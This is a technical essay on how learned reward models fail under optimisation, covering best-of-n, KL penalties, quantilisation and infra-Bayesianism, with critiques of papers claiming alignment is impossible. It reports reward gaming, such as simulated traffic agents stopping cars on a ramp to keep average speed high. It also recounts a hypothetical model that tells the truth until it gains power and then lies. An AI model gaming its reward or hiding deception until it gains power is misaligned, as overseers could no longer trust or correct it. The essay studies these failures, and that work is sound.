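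$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\mu(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r^*(y)| \;\leq\; C\varepsilon.$$

Theorists say that the data cover a system well if $C$ is small. The three-step argument above still works, so the regret against any other system that scores no higher on $\hat r$ is at most $(C + C')\varepsilon$, where $C'$ is the other system's ratio. If the optimised system always picks an option that makes up one in 10,000 training examples, $C$ is 10,000, and an average error of 0.01 gives a bound above 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

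Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call low error with large regret an "error-regret mismatch". They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed error level, some data distributions allow a mismatch. Both hold because how low the error must be depends on the data. If the expected error is $\varepsilon$ and the rarest option makes up a share $p$ of the data, the error on that option can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$, so the developer needs $\varepsilon$ to be well below $p$.

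### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the developer returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the training data consist of the chatbot's ordinary answers. An answer that the chatbot writes with probability $p$ appears among the $n$ with probability at most $np$, so $C$ is at most $n$. The same bound would hold if the developer could select by the true reward, so the regret compared with that ideal selection is at most $2n\varepsilon$.

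With an average error of 0.01, the bound is 0.08 for $n = 4$ and 0.32 for $n = 16$. For $n = 64$ it is 1.28, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. A more careful argument halves these bounds. If the selected answer is not the best one, the two are different members of the batch, so the sum of their errors is at most the batch's total error, which averages $n\varepsilon$.

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers have a flaw that the model misses, so it scores them 1 when they are worth 0. Another 9% are excellent and worth 0.9, and the remaining 90% are ordinary and worth 0.5. The model scores both of these groups correctly, so its average error is 0.01.

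| Answers per prompt | Bound $2n\varepsilon$ | Selecting by true reward | Selecting by score | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 1.28 (empty) | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Choosing from more answers helps the user up to $n = 16$ and then does harm. With 64 answers, the user gets less than the 0.53 that a single random answer is worth, because 47% of batches contain a flawed answer and the model always ranks it highest.

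Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this rise and fall. They measure the model's error by its root mean square $\varepsilon_2$ over the chatbot's ordinary answers, and coverage by the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the answers of a good policy $\pi^*$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot. Call this average $\bar C$. In the example, a policy that always gives an excellent answer has $\bar C = 1/0.09 \approx 11$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

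$$\frac{\bar C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_2.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term falls because the answers are more likely to include a good one, while the second grows because the model has more chances to make a large mistake. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which the regret does grow like $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_2$. Even with the best choice of $n$, best-of-n can lose on the order of $\varepsilon_2^{2/3}$, which is 0.01 if $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.001.

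They also proved a limit for every method that uses only the chatbot and the imperfect reward model. For any $\bar C$ of at least 16 that the chatbot allows, there is a problem on which the method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon_2$. With $\bar C = 100$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.04$, that is 0.1. More computation can't remove this loss, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information.

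### When the questions change

The rule "always longer" was wrong on 34% of Clara's comparisons when 70% of the questions were factual. If only 10% are factual, perhaps because people start using the chatbot for personal advice, its error becomes

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82.$$

Personal questions have become three times as common, so the coverage bound allows an error rate of up to $3 \times 0.34 = 1.02$. This is uninformative, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The rule "always shorter" would now be wrong 18% of the time. More comparisons from the old mix of questions would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong rule.

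Neither of Clara's rules works for both kinds of question. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that a change in the inputs can do as much damage even when the class contains a function that is nearly right everywhere. Suppose a class contains two functions, one off by 0.05 on every input and the other exactly right on 99% of inputs but off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The first has a mean squared error of 0.0025 and the second a little less, so a learner that minimises squared error picks the second, even with unlimited data. If the system then meets only inputs from that 1%, its mean squared error rises to almost 0.25. In general, least squares can multiply the squared misfit by the density ratio $C$, which is 100 here.

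Amortila and colleagues designed a learner that avoids this. It compares each pair of functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by at least three times the misfit, which is 0.15 in the example. The two functions differ by that much only in the bad 1%, where the first is clearly more accurate. With enough data, the learner's squared error is at most 17 times the squared misfit, or 0.0425 here, whichever inputs the system ends up on. But the method appears computationally intractable, and it requires a function in the class that is close to the truth on every input. If the class is only close on average over the training data, no proper learner can rule out the multiplication by $C$. An agnostic guarantee doesn't even assume that the class is close on average.

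### Searching with imperfect features

Regret can also be large when the learner chooses its own data. Suppose it must find the best of many options by trying them. Each option has $d$ features, and some weighted sum of these features predicts every option's reward to within $\varepsilon$. If the learner knew the weights, it would lose at most $2\varepsilon$, but it has to estimate them from the options it tries.

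Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed how hard this can be in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) adapted the argument to single choices in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. In their example, one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. Each option has a feature vector of length 1, and the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. If the learner used the features of the option worth 1 as weights, the weighted sum would be 1 for that option and within $\varepsilon$ of 0 for every other, so the misfit is at most $\varepsilon$.

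A $d$-dimensional space has room for about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/8}$ such vectors. With the 4,096 features of Mistral 7B and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is about 780 million vectors. Each failed attempt rules out only the vector tried, so the learner has to try half of them on average.

The search becomes much cheaper if the developer accepts a larger loss. Lattimore and colleagues choose options whose features point in many different directions and fit the weights by least squares. They need at most about $4d\log\log d$ options, or 35,000 for Mistral's features. The loss is at most

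$$2\varepsilon\big(1 + \sqrt{2d}\big),$$

which is 183 times $\varepsilon$ here. The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because small misfits in the options that the learner tried can add up in the prediction for one that it didn't. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the features would have to predict every reward to within about 0.0005.

Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. Always predicting 0 is wrong for only one option in 780 million, but it doesn't help anyone find that option. Lattimore and colleagues note that in regression on $n$ random examples, the mean squared error is on the order of $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, so the misfit term $\varepsilon^2$ isn't multiplied by $d$.

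Du and colleagues found that the number of attempts an agent needs to learn a task can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. This can happen even if the agent knows where every action leads and the features approximate the value of every policy, once the misfit exceeds a threshold on the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$ for $H$ steps and $d$ features. They attribute the difficulty to distribution mismatch, because the agent doesn't know in which situations its predictions need to be accurate. Their results also imply that learning from demonstrations can take exponentially less data than learning from rewards, presumably because a good demonstrator shows the agent which situations matter.

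The problem is easier if only a few features affect the reward. Dong and Yang (2023) proved in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that if only $s$ of the $d$ features do, a learner can keep its loss within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ by trying on the order of $\varepsilon^{-s}\binom{d}{s}$ options. With 4,096 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 41,000 options if one feature matters, but more than $10^{13}$ if three do. If a loss on the order of $s\varepsilon$ is acceptable, the number of options needs to grow only polynomially with $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

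These are worst cases. Random feature vectors are often nearly perpendicular to each other, as the hard example requires, but the example also needs a reward that is zero almost everywhere. Best-of-n selection doesn't require this search, because its target is only the best answers that the chatbot already writes.

### When a bad fit does no harm

The $2\varepsilon$ bound implies that if the best option beats every other by more than $2\varepsilon$, the system always chooses it. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, found that the system can still choose correctly when the misfit is much larger than this condition allows. In one of their examples, two options have true rewards of 20 and 18, but the model can only assign them $3\theta$ and $\theta$ for some $\theta$. The larger of the two errors is smallest at $\theta = 9.5$, which gives rewards of 28.5 and 9.5. Both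 are off by 8.5, although the true rewards differ by only 2. Yet any mixture of data on the two options leads to a positive $\theta$, so the system always picks the better one.

If the true rewards were 18 and 20, the same model would still pick the first option and lose 2 every time. So the good result depends on the model's built-in bias favouring the better option. For weighted sums of $d$ features, Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact condition. A model can exactly fit the true rewards of any $d$ options whose features determine the weights. If every such fit ranks the truly best option first, least squares does too, whatever mixture of options the data contain. Two standard learning algorithms then have a total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. A developer can't check the condition without the true rewards,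 but it explains why some badly fitted models work well.

Experiments have found both outcomes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately imperfect rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. In five cases, optimising the imperfect reward lowered the true one, and in four of these the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents became more capable. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the passengers stuck. In most cases the two rewards were strongly correlated, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem.

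### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train a chatbot on a reward model usually add a penalty that keeps it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the chatbot before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues give the purpose as preventing the chatbot from exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

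where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new chatbot's answers. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this as an exponential tilt and warns that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. In the example with flawed answers, $\beta = 0.1$ raises their share from 1% to 20%, and $\beta = 0.02$ raises it to 94%.

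Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, analysed what happens when the true reward lies outside the model class. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error, over all prompts and answers, of the best function in the class. Over $T$ rounds, their learner's total regret is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\text{cost of learning} + T\zeta^2\big).$$

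The loss from learning depends on how rich the class is, and it is the only term that remains if $\zeta = 0$. The misfit adds a loss of about $\zeta^2/\beta$ per round, which is much less than $2\zeta$ if $\zeta$ is small.

We can derive the squared dependence on error directly for a learned reward that is within $\zeta$ of the true reward everywhere. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the learned reward and $\pi^*_\beta$ the best policy for the true reward, both with the penalty. The shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The two policies differ only by a factor of $e^{(\hat r - r^*)/\beta}$ and a rescaling, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits their divergence to $\zeta^2/(2\beta^2)$ and the shortfall to $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$. With $\zeta = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.1$ this is 0.002, compared with 0.04 from the $2\varepsilon$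 bound. Small errors do less harm because the penalised policy spreads probability over many answers, so an error shifts the probabilities slightly instead of switching the system from one answer to another.

This regret is relative to the best penalised policy, which may be far from the best possible behaviour. In the example, even a perfect reward model with $\beta = 0.2$ gives an average reward of 0.67, while a system that always gave excellent answers would get 0.9. A smaller $\beta$ would narrow this gap but increase the regret caused by misfit.

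The theorem also requires a limit on the error for every answer. The flawed answers are off by 1, so the bound with $\beta = 0.1$ is a useless 5. The learner must also be given $\zeta$, though Hong and colleagues describe a way to try several values. For tasks with $H$ steps, their bound multiplies the misfit term by $H^3$.

If the errors have no upper limit, the penalty may fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the learned reward of the reference policy's answers exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Then one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.08. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times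 gains at least as much, with a divergence of 0.00015. If these high scores are errors, the user gains almost nothing, because the chatbot otherwise behaves as before.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They tested two open reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. Producing the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 nats. This failure therefore seems unlikely for those models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true value. A reward with an upper limit also rules out the failure, though it doesn't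 prevent the 94% of flawed answers in the example.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic system assumes that its estimates may be too high where it has little evidence. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to selecting among a chatbot's answers by replacing the KL penalty with one on the squared ratio $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

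with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's frequency now grows in proportion to its score above $\lambda$, instead of exponentially. With $\beta = 0.03$ in the example, $\lambda$ is 0.61. Flawed answers become 13 times as frequent and excellent ones almost 10 times as frequent, so the system gives an excellent answer 87% of the time.

With the right $\beta$, the regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\bar C}\,\varepsilon_2$, and no method can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee also doesn't get worse as the chatbot writes more answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

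However, the right $\beta$ depends on $\bar C$ and $\varepsilon_2$, which the developer may not know. If $\beta$ is too large, the system misses improvements that the reward model identified correctly. The method also needs on the order of $\sqrt{\bar C}/\varepsilon_2$ answers per prompt, or about 33 in the example.

A developer can also list several plausible reward functions and maximise the lowest value that any of them assigns. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a training method of this kind and a rule for stopping the optimisation before the true reward can fall. If one plausible function gives the flawed answers a reward of 0, the system avoids them and chooses an excellent answer. But this protection is guaranteed only if the list includes the true reward, and a long list may leave the system with no option that all the functions rate as acceptable.

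### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a milder alternative to maximising. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's answers by score and picks one at random from the top share $q$. It never gives any answer more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy does. If some kind of harm averages $c$ under the reference policy, it averages at most $c/q$ under the quantiliser, even if nobody anticipated it. Among all policies that meet the same $1/q$ limit on how often they give each answer, the quantiliser has the highest expected score.

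With $q = 0.1$ in the example, the top tenth contains all the flawed and excellent answers, so the quantiliser gives a flawed answer 10% of the time. The table compares the methods at a cautious setting and an aggressive one:

| Method | Cautious setting | True reward | Aggressive setting | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n = 16$ | 0.69 | $n = 64$ | 0.47 |
| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.67 | $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.05 |
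| Squared-ratio penalty | $\beta = 0.03$ | 0.78 | $\beta = 0.001$ | 0 |
| Quantilisation | $q = 0.1$ | 0.81 | $q = 0.01$ | 0 |

The cautious quantiliser does best partly because $q = 0.1$ matches the example exactly, whereas a real developer wouldn't know where the good answers end.

A quantiliser can't improve much on its reference policy. If the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in a million times, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ gives it at most once in 100,000. Lowering $q$ raises this limit but weakens the protection in proportion. Kwa and colleagues studied nearly the same procedure, a random choice among answers above a score threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and their tail is sufficiently heavy, the average true value of the chosen answers returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

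The protection also weakens over many decisions. A system that quantilises each of 10 decisions with $q = 0.1$ may follow some sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as often as the reference policy does. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but then the reference policy has to produce complete plans that are good enough to choose from.

### Asking and abstaining

A system can also refer doubtful choices to a person. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, an option that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ must be the best. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the system could act alone whenever one option leads by more than 0.1 and refer the choice otherwise. The number of referrals grows with the misfit, and a system with a poor model will refer almost every choice.

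An average error gives no such limit for individual answers, so a person may have to check the system's top-ranked answer every time. In the example with 64 answers per prompt, the person rejects flawed answers until they find a good one. This takes 1.64 checks per prompt on average and achieves a true reward of 0.90, as high as selecting by the true reward. But the checks help only if the person can recognise the flaw.

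The person's verdicts also provide training data on the answers the optimised system selects, where the old data were thin. Retraining on them improves coverage, though optimising again may expose different flaws. Asking the person doesn't always avoid a long search. In the example of Lattimore and colleagues, the learner gets a correct answer about every option it tries and still needs hundreds of millions of questions.

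### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world behaves. Its usual guarantees assume that the list includes the truth. If it doesn't, the agent may become confident in a wrong hypothesis and act on it. Vanessa Kosoy, with Alexander Appel, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe the whole world, for instance because it is more complex than they are.

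In this theory, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a set $\Theta$ of possible environments (in the full theory, a convex set of probability distributions). The agent judges a policy by its value in the worst environment in the set. If the true environment $e^*$ belongs to $\Theta$ and the agent can learn its class of hypotheses, then in the long run

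$$V(\text{agent}, e^*) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi}\,\min_{e \in \Theta} V(\pi, e) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V(\pi, e)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The same holds for every hypothesis in the class that is true of the environment, so the agent benefits from the most useful one. No hypothesis has to be a complete description of the truth, but at least one has to be correct about the part it covers.

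For example, suppose an agent's only hypothesis is that answers with a source are worth at least 0.7, which leaves the value of other answers open. The agent gives answers with a source and gets at least 0.7, whatever the others are worth. If answers without a source are worth 0.9, it may get 0.2 less than it could each time. To do better, it needs another hypothesis that guarantees a high value for those answers.

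Infra-Bayesianism therefore resembles agnostic learning but uses a different benchmark. An agnostic learner competes with the actual performance of the best function in its class, while an infra-Bayesian agent competes with the value that its best true hypothesis guarantees, which may be low if the hypothesis is vague. Unlike the standard agnostic guarantee, the theory covers agents whose actions change what they see later.

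The agent also has to be able to learn the class, which may be impossible if one early mistake can do permanent damage. Even when learning is possible, finding the policy with the best worst-case performance over a large set of environments can take too much computation. Kosoy has proved explicit regret bounds for some simpler problems, in which the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and the hypotheses have a linear structure.

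## Testing published claims that the gap can or cannot be closed

Several recent works claim to prove that AI systems can't fully match human values. An opposite argument holds that a large enough network can represent any preference, so that no gap need remain. Five questions help to test claims of both kinds:

1. What is the target, for example people's choices or what would be good for them?
2. What is the model class?
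3. Which part of the gap does the proof bound?
4. Does the bound vanish with more data or computation?
5. Which assumption carries the result?

Even the target of the fit is often unclear. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in.

### Claims about learning from imperfect comparisons

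*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies systems that learn from comparisons when people's judgments are biased on some prompts. In its model, a share $\alpha$ of prompts is hard. The learner is in one of two worlds, + or −, which have different best answers to the hard prompts but the same rewards everywhere else. Following the best policy for the wrong world lowers reward by $\gamma$ on average. On a hard prompt, people choose the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in world + and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in world −. On all other prompts they choose at random.

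Gaikwad's theorem is that with at most $n$ comparisons, any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

Suppose 5% of prompts are hard, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then $\gamma$ is at most 0.05 and $\kappa$ is about 0.081. The bound is at most 0.0125 with no comparisons, 0.0002 with 1,000 and $3 \cdot 10^{-20}$ with 10,000. As stated, it bounds estimation error, which disappears with more data, so it doesn't support the subtitle.

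However, the setup contains a permanent gap that the formula misses. Suppose a hard prompt has two answers, A and B. In world +, A is better and people choose it 60% of the time. Gaikwad's simulations define world − by reversing the rewards on hard prompts, so B is better there. But people in world − choose the better answer only 40% of the time, which means they also choose A 60% of the time. The comparisons look the same in both worlds, however many the learner collects. The outcome depends on what differs between the worlds:

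| What differs | World + | World − | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and bias | A is better, 60% choose A | B is better, 60% choose A | The learner can't tell the worlds apart |
| Rewards only | A is better, 60% choose A | B is better, 40% choose A | The majority is right, and the gap vanishes with data |
| Bias only | A is better, 60% choose A | A is better, 40% choose A | Both worlds have the same best policy, so $\gamma = 0$ |

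Gaikwad's definitions match the first row. There, as in the identifiability theorems about irrational people, the learner can't infer the values from the choices. However much data it has, it can't do better than toss a coin between the two policies, which loses $\gamma/2$ on average.

Gaikwad's remedy is a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard prompts. The learner then asks about those prompts and follows the majority. The proof assumes that the majority differs between the worlds, but it doesn't in the first row, so the oracle doesn't help there. The learner needs to find out whether the majority is right. Five independent judgments from someone who is right 90% of the time would be enough to identify the world 99% of the time.

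In the second row, the theorem is sound, but people are usually right about the hard prompts and the learner only needs enough comparisons. Gaikwad presents the work as a working paper open to critique, and describes simulations but reports no results from them.

Gaikwad also proves a lower bound on loss that more data can't reduce. If three objectives each have a different best answer on some prompts, no policy can give all three their best answer. If this happens on 5% of prompts, and a wrong answer lowers an objective's score by at least 0.6, then at least one objective falls 0.01 or more short of its best possible average score. This loss comes from the developer's choice of a target that combines incompatible objectives.

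In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis mainly about the limits of language models' reasoning, Guo (2026) claims that preference learning suddenly needs many more comparisons if the Bradley–Terry formula is even slightly wrong. Suppose a learner compares $k$ items whose true scores differ by at least $\Delta$. If the formula is exact, the learner needs on the order of $k\log k/\Delta^2$ comparisons. If the real choice probabilities depart from the formula by any $\gamma > 0$, Guo claims that the learner needs about $k^2/\gamma^2$. For an assistant that interprets regulations, with $\gamma \approx 0.08$, Guo recommends about 15,000 comparisons instead of 800.

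By this formula, a worse fit reduces the number of comparisons needed. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.16 would cut it from 15,000 to 3,750. But in Guo's full proof, $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the departure. A limit of 0.16 allows everything that a limit of 0.08 does, so raising the limit can't make the worst case easier.

The learning goal also changes between Guo's two versions of the proof. In the short version, the learner must put every pair of neighbouring items in the right order. Guo argues that only a fraction $4/k$ of the comparisons are informative and that each carries at most about $4\Delta^2/\gamma^2$ of information. Together, these figures imply that the learner needs on the order of $k^2\gamma^2/\Delta^2$ comparisons. This number shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ does, so the argument gives no jump.

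In the full version, the learner only has to find the top item among $k$. People prefer one item to another with probability $0.5 + \gamma$, while the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 0.5. By this argument, the learner needs about $\log k/(4\gamma^2)$ comparisons. Guo then replaces this expression with $k^2/\gamma^2$ by setting $\Delta = 1/k$, although the original expression doesn't contain $\Delta$. For 500 items and $\gamma = 0.08$, the derived expression gives 243 comparisons, while the claimed one gives 39 million.

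The factor $1/\gamma^2$ arises because $\gamma$ is now the margin by which one item beats another. When that margin is small, it takes many comparisons to tell which item wins, whether or not the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

If the goal stays the same, a tiny misfit can't cause a jump. Each choice differs from what the formula would produce with probability at most $\gamma$, so a set of $N$ comparisons is unaffected with probability at least $1 - N\gamma$. In Guo's simulations, learning about 100 items without any misfit took 1,847 comparisons. With $\gamma$ at one in a million, at least 99.8% of such datasets would be unchanged, and any learner would do almost as well.

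The agnostic goal of finding a nearly best ranking also avoids the need for a quadratic number of comparisons. Rankings of $k$ items have VC dimension $k-1$, because a learner can compare at most $k-1$ pairs without the possibility of a cycle. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows in proportion to $k$ for a given $L^*$ and margin, and changes gradually with $L^*$.

Guo claims the jump only for the growth rate as the number of items becomes very large, and only for learners that compare randomly chosen pairs. Choosing pairs carefully could restore the lower rate. In the simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items. Misfit may therefore greatly increase the number of comparisons the tested methods need, but this doesn't show that every learner would need as many.

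### Claims about the cost of communication and computation

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. A group of $N$ agents, some human and some AI, considers $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of the $D$ possible states of a task. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their expected values for each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

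Nayebi proves that for $N$ agents to approximately agree on $M$ objectives, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to $MN^2$, even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable".

This growth rate alone is modest. For 100 objectives and 1,000 agents, $MN^2$ is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, ignoring constants. That is still 100,000 yes-or-no answers per agent, which is a lot to ask of a person. The number of bits becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives does, as in Nayebi's extreme case of a separate objective for every state. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work, Nayebi considers the number of values a more serious problem than the number of agents, since AI systems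 often don't need to agree with each other as long as they agree with people.

With additional assumptions about how the agents communicate, Nayebi's lower bound also grows in proportion to $D$, the number of states. This makes the bound much larger, because 100 yes-or-no features give about $10^{30}$ states.

However, a communication cost doesn't limit how good the fit can eventually be. In an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi proved that the agents can always reach agreement. For two agents and one objective, on the order of

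$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages are enough. The agents can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like by exchanging more messages, so this is not an approximation error.

The dependence on $D$ comes from the different starting beliefs and from allowing the objective to be any function of the state. Scott Aaronson showed that two agents with the same starting beliefs need only on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, whatever the value of $D$, which is about 2,000 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. A restricted model class also avoids the dependence on $D$, because the learner can generalise from one input to another. For example, 100 yes-or-no features allow $10^{30}$ possible inputs, but for a weighted-sum rule on those features, the earlier agnostic formula gives about 260,000 comparisons at $L^* = 0.25$ and a margin of 0.01.

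Agreement also differs from fit. A person and an AI system may both expect an answer to be harmless and both be wrong. Conversely, suppose the person values two answers at 0.9 and 0.2, and the AI system values them at 0.7 and 0.4. They disagree by 0.2 on each answer, but the system still picks the one the person prefers.

Nayebi also calls reward hacking "globally inevitable" when agents have finite samples and the number of states is large, because the samples miss rare, high-loss states. For example, 100,000 random samples have a 90% chance of missing a state that occurs once in a million samples on average. This is the coverage problem that makes optimising a learned reward risky, and Nayebi accepts that enough resources to cover the whole state space would remove it. The lower bound allows for any bounded reward function, so the agent can't assume that a rare state resembles the ones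 it has seen.

In a talk on the paper, Nayebi recommended choosing small sets of objectives and concentrating on the most important states. One proposed target is corrigibility, which includes accepting correction and not interfering with the off-switch. Nayebi's version gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority, with usefulness last. A reader of the summary objected that such an agent would in practice consider only the first objective unless it was certain about the outcome. Nayebi replied that the agent checks the safety objectives one step at a time, without relying on long-range predictions. The reader accepted this for the formal model but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that is short-sighted in the right way.

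Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim that computation imposes a stricter limit. Their "Alignment Trilemma" is that no system trained on human feedback can represent diverse human values, remain affordable to train and be robust to attacks and changing conditions. They state that being both representative and robust takes a number of operations proportional to at least

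$$\frac{2^d}{\varepsilon^2 n\,\delta},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the context. For $d = 50$, the numerator is about $10^{15}$.

The paper's definitions don't match its claim. Under its definition, a policy is $\varepsilon$-representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the average value that people assign to it. A policy that everyone hates therefore counts as perfectly representative if the reward model scores it correctly. So does a policy that 99% of people value at 1 and 1% value at 0, as long as the estimate is 0.99.

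If values lie between 0 and 1, a random poll of 18,400 people can estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The required sample size is the same for a town and for the whole world. Sahoo and colleagues say that global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples.

A policy is called $\delta$-robust if its average value stays above a minimum, $V_{\min}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over random disturbances. About 3,000 random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, so a developer doesn't have to test every possible context.

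A useless chatbot that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" can meet all three conditions. It is easy to build, a poll can measure its average value, and no trick prompt changes its output. If people value it at 0.2 and $V_{\min}$ is 0.1, it is also robust. A higher $V_{\min}$ would rule it out, but Sahoo and colleagues don't specify one. To argue that robustness is intractable, they switch to requiring good performance under the worst possible disturbance, which is stricter and NP-hard to check in general. Like other worst-case hardness results, this doesn't show that the cases developers face are hard.

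The paper states the exponential bound without deriving it. It also uses $n$ for the population size and puts $n$ in the denominator, so the bound would fall as the population grows, which is the opposite of what the paper claims.

Sahoo and colleagues call their work a position paper and acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" may overstate the resources needed in specific settings. They also warn that developers could misuse the result to excuse biased systems.

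The concern about small, similar groups of annotators doesn't depend on the theorem. In the paper's example, annotators in San Francisco call an assertive answer helpful, while annotators in Tokyo call it harmful. A developer can remove this disagreement's contribution to the noise floor by recording the user's location and collecting comparisons from both cities.

### Claims from philosophy

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) calls alignment "a fool's errand". Arvan argues that a language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity on a certain date (January 1, 2026, in his example) and then lie. Both functions fit all data from before that date. Since infinitely many such functions fit any set of tests, Arvan concludes that no test can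 show that a model is aligned.

Learning theory supports one premise of this argument. If the class contains every function, data on some inputs determine nothing about the others. But a developer can measure how often the function fails without identifying it, by testing it on fresh inputs of the same kind, however many functions fit the data.

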